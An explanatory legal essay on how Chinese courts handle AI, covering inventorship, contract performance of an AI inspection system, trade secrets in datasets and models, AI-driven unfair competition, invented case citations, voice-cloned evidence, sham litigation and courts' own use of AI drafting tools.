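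Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對*, propose lowering the standard for a creative contribution and judging inventiveness against a more capable ordinary specialist. Ms Shao could then be the inventor of the top-ranked molecule, but the patent might still fail because any chemist with the same software would have found it. This seems a better way to stop people from patenting whatever an AI lists first, because an examiner can investigate what the software makes easy more readily than what one chemist was thinking. The proposal would, however, make patents harder to get for inventors who can't afford such software.

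### When an AI system underperforms

Chinese courts hear far more cases about technology contracts than about data. They concluded 10,402 first-instance technology contract cases in 2025, covering every kind of technology, according to Mondaq's *SPC Released Guiding Cases on Boosting Judicial IP Protection for Technological Innovation*.

The Opinions address the performance of technology contracts separately, and People's Court Daily lists liability for breach among the problems that led to this. But the court's publicity describes no special standard of performance for AI. The basic question is therefore the one set by the Civil Code, whether the supplier delivered what the contract promised.

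Suppose a factory pays a developer 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000) for a camera system that finds cracked tiles. The contract requires the system to be "at least 95% accurate". They test it on 10,000 tiles, of which 100 are cracked.

| System | Cracked tiles it finds | Good tiles it rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that passes every tile | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
| The one the developer delivers | 60 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97.6% |
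| A more cautious one | 95 of 100 | 600 of 9,900 | 93.95% |

The delivered system meets the contract although it misses 40 cracked tiles. A system that did nothing would also meet it, while the one the factory would probably prefer would breach it. When a contract is unclear about quality, the Code lets a judge apply official or industry standards or, failing those, the usual standard or one that suits the contract's purpose. The factory could argue that "accurate" must mean good at finding cracks, but the developer would reply that 95% is already clear.

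If the system had scored 90%, the factory would not have to prove that the developer was careless, because liability for breach of contract usually doesn't depend on fault. It could demand repairs, a lower price or damages, and could end the contract if the system was useless for its purpose. But Article 858 of the Code gives a defence to a developer building something new, though not to a company that sold a finished product. If the project fails because of a technical difficulty that the developer can't overcome, and the contract doesn't allocate that risk, the parties share the loss reasonably. The developer might argue that no camera can pick out hairline cracks in glossy black tiles, but that would be hard to maintain if a competitor sells one that does. Whoever discovers the difficulty must also tell the other side promptly or bear the extra loss.

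The developer may also blame the factory, for example, if the factory supplied only photographs taken in summer daylight and the system fails under winter lighting. A contract can prevent most of this argument. It should set separate limits for missed cracks and wrongly rejected tiles, and require a test on tiles from the factory's production line that the developer has not used in training. It should also specify the lighting and the types of tile, and require a new test whenever the factory changes its glaze or the developer changes the underlying model.

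Ownership is easier to overlook. Article 861 of the Code lets both parties use the know-how from a commissioned project and pass it on, unless they have agreed who may use it. The developer must deliver it to the customer before passing it on, but could then sell the adapted system to a rival tile factory. A factory that wants to prevent this needs a clause prohibiting such sales, and another about its photographs.

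Many of these disputes go to arbitration instead of court. Zhao Yuxian and colleagues at Han Kun warn in *AI 纠纷解决（一）* (2026) that evidence in AI contract disputes is easily lost. For example, a developer can overwrite the version that failed. They welcome the revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026, which expressly allows orders requiring a party to do or stop doing something during arbitration and requires courts to deal promptly with requests to preserve evidence.

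### A copied dataset or model

Suppose an engineer leaves the developer for a competitor and takes 400,000 labelled photographs of tiles and the trained model's parameters. The developer cannot rely on a general right of ownership in data, because Chinese law has none. According to Sun Haoliang, the Opinions protect interests in data by extending the rules on copyright, trade secrets and unfair competition to the AI industry. Under Article 2, judges are also to explore ways of protecting new kinds of rights and interests. The article on data covers its use as well as its protection, since a company may hold one dataset and want to train on another. People whose personal information or copyrighted works are in a dataset have their own claims.

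The developer's best claim is probably for theft of a trade secret. The developer has to show that the photographs and parameters were not generally known and had commercial value, and that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret, such as using passwords and confidentiality agreements.

It then has to put a price on them. One of the nine unfair-competition cases that the Supreme People's Court published on 9 September 2026 offers a way to do this, although it involved an engineering project and not AI. A company had won the project only by using another's technical secrets. People's Court Daily reports that the court held that what the technology supplier earned from such a project can generally serve as the measure of the secret's value. It also applied double punitive damages to the engineering company, which had acted knowingly and had seriously breached its contract. If the tile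 developer's competitor earned 1 million yuan for the technical part of a project it won with the stolen model, a judge could start from that sum without having to estimate the value of the model itself.

Beijing courts have used competition law to protect an AI model. Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025) calls the case the first in China over the unauthorised use of another company's model structure and parameters. The video app Douyin had trained a model that turned people into comic-book characters, and the camera app B612 offered a similar effect using the same structure and parameters. The courts held that this was unfair competition, so Douyin didn't need to show that the parameters were a copyright work, which would have been difficult because no person writes them.

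If the developer had displayed its photographs on a public website, they would no longer be secret, but the Anti-Unfair Competition Law could still protect them. Since October 2025, it has forbidden businesses from using improper means, such as fraud or getting around technical barriers, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. This rule would clearly cover a competitor that broke through a login page to copy the photographs.

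It is harder to classify a competitor that buys ordinary access to the developer's system, submits a million pictures and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor may have broken the terms of use, but it has not copied any files or bypassed any technical barriers. A judge would have to decide whether a breach of those terms alone makes the means improper. The argument for liability is strongest if the competitor used the answers to build a direct substitute, because it then saved most of the cost of labelling the pictures itself.

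### Taking a rival's users

Only one of the nine cases concerned the use of AI to attract a competitor's customers. A company that sold inventory software used AI to generate titles in bulk from the Chinese term for such software, and then to write an article for each title describing and reviewing a rival's product. The company published the articles on its website with links to its own software, so that people who searched for the rival would find them. According to Yicai, a district court in Wuxi held that this diverted the rival's users and polluted the internet with junk, and awarded compensation.

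The judges relied on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which requires businesses to act honestly, because none of the specific prohibitions fitted. *最高人民法院发布2026年人民法院反不正当竞争典型案例* (2026), the official collection, describes the reviews as fabricated. The fabrication matters because companies are allowed to compare themselves with competitors. A reviewer who had tested both products and used AI to write up the results should face little risk under this ruling.

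Two of the other cases concern older technology but could guide judges on AI agents, which are programs that operate apps and websites for a user. In Guangzhou, a company sold delivery riders a device that refreshed the order list and grabbed orders faster than a person could. The court ordered the company to pay 3 million yuan (roughly $420,000) because the device harmed the platform, customers, restaurants and the riders who didn't use it. The other case concerned "transcoding", in which one service takes another's web pages and rebuilds them inside its own product. Transcoding is unfair competition if it goes beyond what is necessary, systematically replaces the other product's main functions and makes money from the replacement.

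The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has held a public hearing in a dispute over "AI agent traffic hijacking", according to the April–May 2026 issue of Merits & Tree's newsletter. The phrase could cover different kinds of conduct. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight on a particular travel app. If the agent reads the app's prices and then books through a partner of the agent's maker, it has used the app's work to take away a customer who had chosen that app. The transcoding case supports liability in that situation. If the agent books on the app as instructed, the app loses only the chance to show the traveller advertisements.

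A judge should be reluctant to call the second situation hijacking. The traveller chose to use an agent, and if platforms had a right to human attention, they could ban any tool that saved their customers time. The platform has a better argument if the agent, like the riders' device, gives its user an advantage over other people, for example by taking every cheap seat within a second of its release.

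## AI in the courtroom: evidence, filings and crimes

In 2025 the Tongzhou District People's Court in Beijing heard a dispute over company shares that one person held on behalf of another. The claimant's lawyer, surnamed Yang, supported the claim with cases that an AI system had invented and Yang had not checked. The judges severely criticised Yang in their judgment, which is now in the People's Court Case Database, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *最高法答南都* (2026).

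Most earlier judgments don't bind Chinese courts, but the Supreme People's Court wants judges to decide similar cases alike. Lawyers therefore often file a case-search report, which summarises earlier decisions that favour their client. If neither the judge nor the other side looks up the citations, an invented case may affect the ruling.

### What litigants must check and disclose

Under the Opinions, anyone who files a pleading, case-search report or similar material generated with AI must first check that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases in it are real and accurate. They must tell the court about the AI assistance when they file and are legally responsible for the contents. Si Yanli told Southern Metropolis Daily that litigants cannot escape responsibility by blaming an "AI hallucination" or arguing that technology is neutral. Courts had already found several sets of invented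 cases, and the Chinese press had reported on the problem in January 2026.

The lawyer has to read the judgment as well as check that the case exists, because a chatbot can attach a false ruling to a real case number. Reading it may be impossible, since the courts' public website has never held every decision. A careful lawyer would leave out a case they could not find, or tell the judge where the reference came from.

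The duties also apply to people without a lawyer. Suppose a delivery rider sues for unpaid wages using a claim written by a chatbot, and the claim misstates an article of the Labour Contract Law. He has broken the rule, but the judge is supposed to know the law and can easily correct the mistake. It would be reasonable to expect much more of a lawyer, who is paid to know the law.

It is less clear how much AI assistance a litigant has to disclose. A lawyer might use AI to translate a contract, fix grammar or summarise search results, then write the pleading without it. The duty covers material "generated" with AI, which suggests that correcting grammar does not count, but a translation might. A useful disclosure would name the tool and the parts of the document it produced, because judges will soon ignore a standard sentence that appears on every filing.

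Judges will also find the disclosure duty hard to enforce. They usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a pleading, so they will mostly discover undisclosed use when a citation turns out to be false. A lawyer who uses AI, checks everything and tells nobody will probably never be caught. Courts therefore depend mainly on the duty to verify to keep AI errors out of filings. When lawyers do disclose AI use, it mainly helps judges decide what to check first.

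Punishing a careless lawyer is also difficult. The fines and detention for forged evidence do not clearly cover Yang's conduct, because a precedent is a legal argument, not evidence of what happened between the parties. Yang also seems to have been careless rather than dishonest. Unless the lawyer knew the cases were false, a judge may have to rely on public criticism or a report to the body that disciplines lawyers.

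### How a judge tests a suspected fake

Judges can check a suspicious precedent by looking it up, but they cannot verify a private conversation that way. Article 17 requires courts to guide the parties and call on experts, and Zhao notes that the Opinions also contain guidance on evaluating AI-generated evidence. Judges will have to apply this guidance together with the ordinary rules on electronic evidence, most of which are in a 2019 judicial interpretation.

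Under those rules, a party who relies on a digital file must provide the original, or a copy or printout that they treat as equivalent. The judge considers whether the file is complete and whether the device and software that made and stored it were reliable, and cannot rely on a doubtful recording alone to establish a fact.

The judge normally presumes that a file is authentic if it comes from a neutral platform or if a notary has certified its contents, unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. The presumption about notaries is risky for cloned voices, because a notary can certify that a recording was on a phone and what words it contains, but cannot know whether a person ever spoke them.

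AI can also alter a genuine recording. If a party uses an AI tool to remove traffic noise from a recorded conversation, the tool may generate likely words where the noise had covered the speech. The party should also file the original recording so that the judge and an expert can compare the two.

Some litigants may offer a chatbot's answer as evidence, for instance that a signature on a contract is forged. A judge should give this almost no weight. A forensic examiner has to explain the method used and can be questioned in court, but a chatbot can't reliably do either.

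### A disputed recording, from objection to ruling

Suppose Ms Fan says she lent Mr Bai 180,000 yuan (roughly $25,000) in cash in March 2026, without a written agreement. Her main evidence is a 40-second recording of a phone call on 3 November, in which a man promises to repay "the 180,000" before Spring Festival. Mr Bai says the voice is an AI clone.

The judge should first ask him why he thinks so. He answers that he never spoke to Ms Fan that evening, and that anyone could have cloned his voice from the cooking videos he posts online. His answer is a reason to examine the recording. He does not have to prove that it is fake, because Ms Fan is relying on it and so has to prove that it is genuine.

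Her lawyer has filed a copy that she sent through a messaging app, which may have removed information about when and how her phone made the recording. The judge asks for the phone and the original file, then looks for the hidden label that AI companies must add to the audio they generate. A label naming a voice-cloning service would be strong evidence against her, but a missing label proves little because a forger could have deleted it or used a model that never added one.

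Next, the judge looks for records that neither party controls. Ms Fan can ask the court to obtain the phone company's records if she can't get them herself. The records show a 43-second call between the two numbers at 8:14 that evening. She could still have made a fake to match a real call, but Mr Bai's claim that they never spoke now looks false.

If the judge still has doubts, he tells Ms Fan that she needs a forensic examination and sets a deadline for requesting one. She must pay for it in advance, and if she refuses, the judge can treat the recording as unproven. The examiner finds no cuts and thinks the voice is consistent with Mr Bai's, but cannot rule out a good clone. Each side may bring a specialist to question this finding. Results like this will probably become common as voice cloning improves, because finding no traces of AI does not prove that nobody used it.

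The judge therefore has to consider the rest of the evidence. Ms Fan's bank statement shows that she withdrew 180,000 yuan on the day of the alleged loan, and a week later Mr Bai wrote to her, "Thanks again, you saved the shop." In an ordinary civil case, a judge only needs to find a fact highly probable, so this judge can reasonably accept the recording and order Mr Bai to repay the money.

| What the court finds | Likely ruling |
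|---|---|
| Original file, matching phone record, cash withdrawal and message | The recording is genuine and Ms Fan wins |
| Only a forwarded copy, an uncertain expert and no other evidence | The recording can't prove the loan by itself and she loses |
| A real loan, but Ms Fan cloned the voice | The court rejects the recording and can punish her, though other evidence may still prove the loan |
| No loan, and Ms Fan cloned the voice | The court dismisses the claim and can punish her, and she may face prosecution |

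Mr Bai also takes a risk by calling a genuine recording fake, because the 2019 rules let a court punish a party who deliberately makes false statements that obstruct the trial. Judges should be willing to use this power, since voice cloning has made it easy to cast doubt on any recording, and dispelling that doubt is expensive. Ms Fan had to pay for an expert only because Mr Bai denied a call he remembered.

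### Evidence that AI collects or provokes

The court's press release lists improper evidence-gathering with AI among the misconduct the Opinions address. Under the general rule in the court's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law, judges cannot rely on evidence if making or obtaining it seriously infringed another person's rights, broke a legal prohibition or seriously offended public order and good morals.

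Ms Fan may normally record her own phone call without telling Mr Bai. If she had an AI agent guess his email password and search his messages for the word "loan", the judge should exclude what it found. She could probably let the agent read his public posts to find out whether he had spent a large amount of cash in March, because she is looking for evidence about the debt. But if the agent also works out that he has a serious illness, she has no good reason to tell the court.

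The word "seriously" allows a judge to admit evidence that someone obtained through a minor intrusion and still let the other party claim compensation for the intrusion. This compromise makes sense when the evidence is important, though it gives litigants some incentive to intrude and pay compensation later.

Claimants can also use AI to create the events they complain about. Si described litigants who fabricate facts by deleting or changing AI labels, entering particular instructions, showing only selected results or interfering with a system so that it makes mistakes. For example, a restaurant owner might ask a chatbot to write a story in which his restaurant poisons its guests. He then crops his instruction out of the screenshot, sends the chatbot's provider a notice and sues when it does nothing. The screenshot shows real output, but he has invented the facts that would make the provider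 liable.

Honest claimants also have to test AI systems, and their tests can be hard to distinguish from fabrication. An artist such as Ms Qin needs to show that an image app generates a fox like hers before the developer has to produce evidence about its training. If she uploads her own drawing as a reference and hides this from the court, the developer has to explain a similarity that she created. If she types 200 ordinary requests and gets one close copy, the copy is real evidence, but the judge should know about the other 199. Claimants should therefore save every request and result. The Opinions treat a suit based on selective evidence as a sham only if the claimant uses that evidence to fabricate the facts of the case.

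### Fines, detention and prosecution

The Opinions refer judges dealing with evidence forged with AI to Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law, which allows fines and detention according to how serious the conduct is. An individual can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and detained for up to 15 days. An organisation can be fined between 50,000 and 1 million yuan. The president of the court has to approve these penalties, and the person can ask the next higher court to reconsider them.

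The judge must also dismiss the claim in a sham suit, where someone invents the facts of the case. The Civil Procedure Law used to refer only to parties who colluded, such as two friends who invented a debt to keep property from a real creditor. Since January 2024 it has expressly covered a person who invents a claim alone. This change is relevant to AI because a person with a voice-cloning app can fake the other party's words without an accomplice.

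Sham litigation can also be a crime, with a prison term of up to three years, or up to seven in serious cases. Under a 2018 judicial interpretation, the crime covers people who invent a legal relationship and a dispute. If Ms Fan never lent any money, she could be prosecuted. If she did lend the money and faked the recording because she had lost the proof, the crime would generally not apply, since the dispute was real, but she could still face a fine and detention.

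A friend who cloned the voice for her could be in a worse position, because helping a party forge evidence is a separate crime when the circumstances are serious, even if the debt was real. None of these rules depends on AI, so a forged paper receipt would lead to the same penalties.

### Crimes committed with AI

Article 20 also covers crimes outside the courtroom. People's Court Daily lists fraud, insult, defamation, infringing personal information, and causing harm by evading the checks in a driver-assistance system. Finder points out that Article 20 creates no new offence. In China, only a statute could do so.

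Suppose a man clones a student's voice, calls her mother and persuades her to send 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) for an emergency operation. He has committed fraud, just as he would have by imitating the voice himself. Because the amount is over 30,000 yuan, national guidance on telecom fraud from 2016 puts his sentence between three and ten years in prison. AI may affect the sentence within that range, for instance if it let him call hundreds of families in a day.

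Defamation is harder to prosecute. The Criminal Law punishes it only in serious circumstances, and under a 2013 interpretation a false post usually meets this test if people view it at least 5,000 times or repost it at least 500 times. Victims normally have to bring the case themselves, unless the defamation seriously harms public order or the national interest. A woman whose former boyfriend shows a fake video of her to 20 colleagues may therefore have a strong civil claim but no criminal case for defamation. If the video is sexual, he may have committed a different crime.

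The policy also calls for caution towards innovative conduct (Article 2), but the text does not define "innovative". Zhang Jun was equally general in March 2026 when he claimed that courts had allowed a margin for error in innovation.

The difference could matter most in cases involving data. Dang reports that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data security breaches, a category much wider than AI. Suppose a start-up copies a million pages from a website to train a model. If the pages were open to everyone, a judge should usually leave the dispute to civil law. If the start-up's engineers broke through a login system, they may have committed the crime of illegally obtaining computer data, and their plan to build something new could at most support a lighter sentence.

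Developers whose tools other people misuse have a better argument. The crime of assisting online offences requires knowing that someone else is using the internet to commit a crime. A volunteer who publishes a general voice model doesn't have that knowledge just because fraud is possible, but someone who sells a face-swapping program designed to defeat a bank's identity check would find it very hard to deny that knowledge.

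### What judges may use AI for

According to a University of Oxford guide, Chinese courts have used software to help with sentencing since 2006, when a district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. Courts now also use the "206 System" and similar platforms, which analyse facts, check evidence against standard requirements and propose sentencing ranges, according to the university's AI Justice Atlas.

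The Supreme People's Court set the main limits on courts' use of AI in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its results only for reference and remain responsible for their decisions. Judges and other users can choose whether to accept AI's help and can stop using it at any time.

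The 2022 document also sets targets for expanding the use of AI in the courts. In the Chinese text, the court aimed to basically complete a judicial AI system by 2025 that would noticeably reduce judges' routine work. By 2030, AI is to support every stage of a case at a high level. In November 2024 the court released Faxin (法信), a large language model for legal work that can help with tasks such as finding relevant law and drafting documents.

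By November 2026 some intermediate and basic courts were testing an AI application in the courts' national case-handling system. The Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) reports that the application uses a model the courts trained on laws, judicial interpretations and many decided cases. The court was also drafting new opinions on AI-assisted adjudication, and Zhang Jun chaired two meetings to discuss them. Participants included legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from central bodies.

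They agreed that judges must lead and technology must assist, that quality must come before speed, and that courts must not rush to be first. Some saw an advantage in keeping the application inside the courts' own network, where unreliable material from the internet is less likely to affect it. Others raised problems that the slogan about judges leading does not solve. One pointed out that young judges may never learn to write a judgment if a model always writes the first draft. Another wanted the court to consult more front-line judges. An official proposed ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs, and an independent-minded evaluation afterwards.

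The main difficulty is that a judge can keep the power to decide but stop using it. Suppose a judge with 300 cases a year receives an AI-drafted judgment in each one. The first 50 drafts are good, so the judge reads the next 50 quickly and later signs them without reading. In *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents in courts, researchers working with the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court welcome agents for serving documents, entering information and answering simple queries, but warn that agents could hollow out the courts' core powers.

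### Whether courts have to disclose their own use

Under the September 2026 Opinions, if Ms Fan's lawyer uses a chatbot to write her claim, the lawyer has to tell the judge. This disclosure duty applies to litigation participants, so it does not require the judge to tell Ms Fan if a model drafted the judgment.

The transparency principle in the 2022 Opinions requires courts to explain what their AI systems can do and where their limits lie, and the systems must be open to review by the bodies responsible for them. A party might learn from this that a court owns a drafting tool, but not whether the judge used it in her case or what it suggested. The points of agreement that the Supreme People's Court published after the November meetings also don't mention telling the parties about AI use.

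There are reasons to treat judges differently from lawyers. A judge has no stake in the result, whereas a lawyer may be tempted to file something doubtful to please a client. Judges have never had to disclose which parts of a judgment an assistant drafted, and their discussions about a case are confidential. A party who thinks the judgment is wrong can appeal, whether a person or AI wrote it.

The comparison with an assistant is weak because an assistant works for one court, whereas a model used by courts across the country can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. An appeal may not correct the mistake if the appeal judges use the same model. Ms Fan's lawyer could at least look for this kind of error if the judgment disclosed that AI had assessed the recording.

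A limited duty to disclose AI use would meet most of the objections. A court could add one line to the judgment when AI had assessed evidence, proposed a sentence or drafted the reasoning, without revealing what the judges discussed. It would not need to disclose that software had scheduled a hearing or corrected spelling. The duty would also be easier to enforce against courts than against lawyers, because the application runs inside the courts' own system, which could record each use automatically. The new opinions on AI-assisted adjudication are still a draft, so the Supreme People's Court can add this duty before it extends the pilot to more courts.
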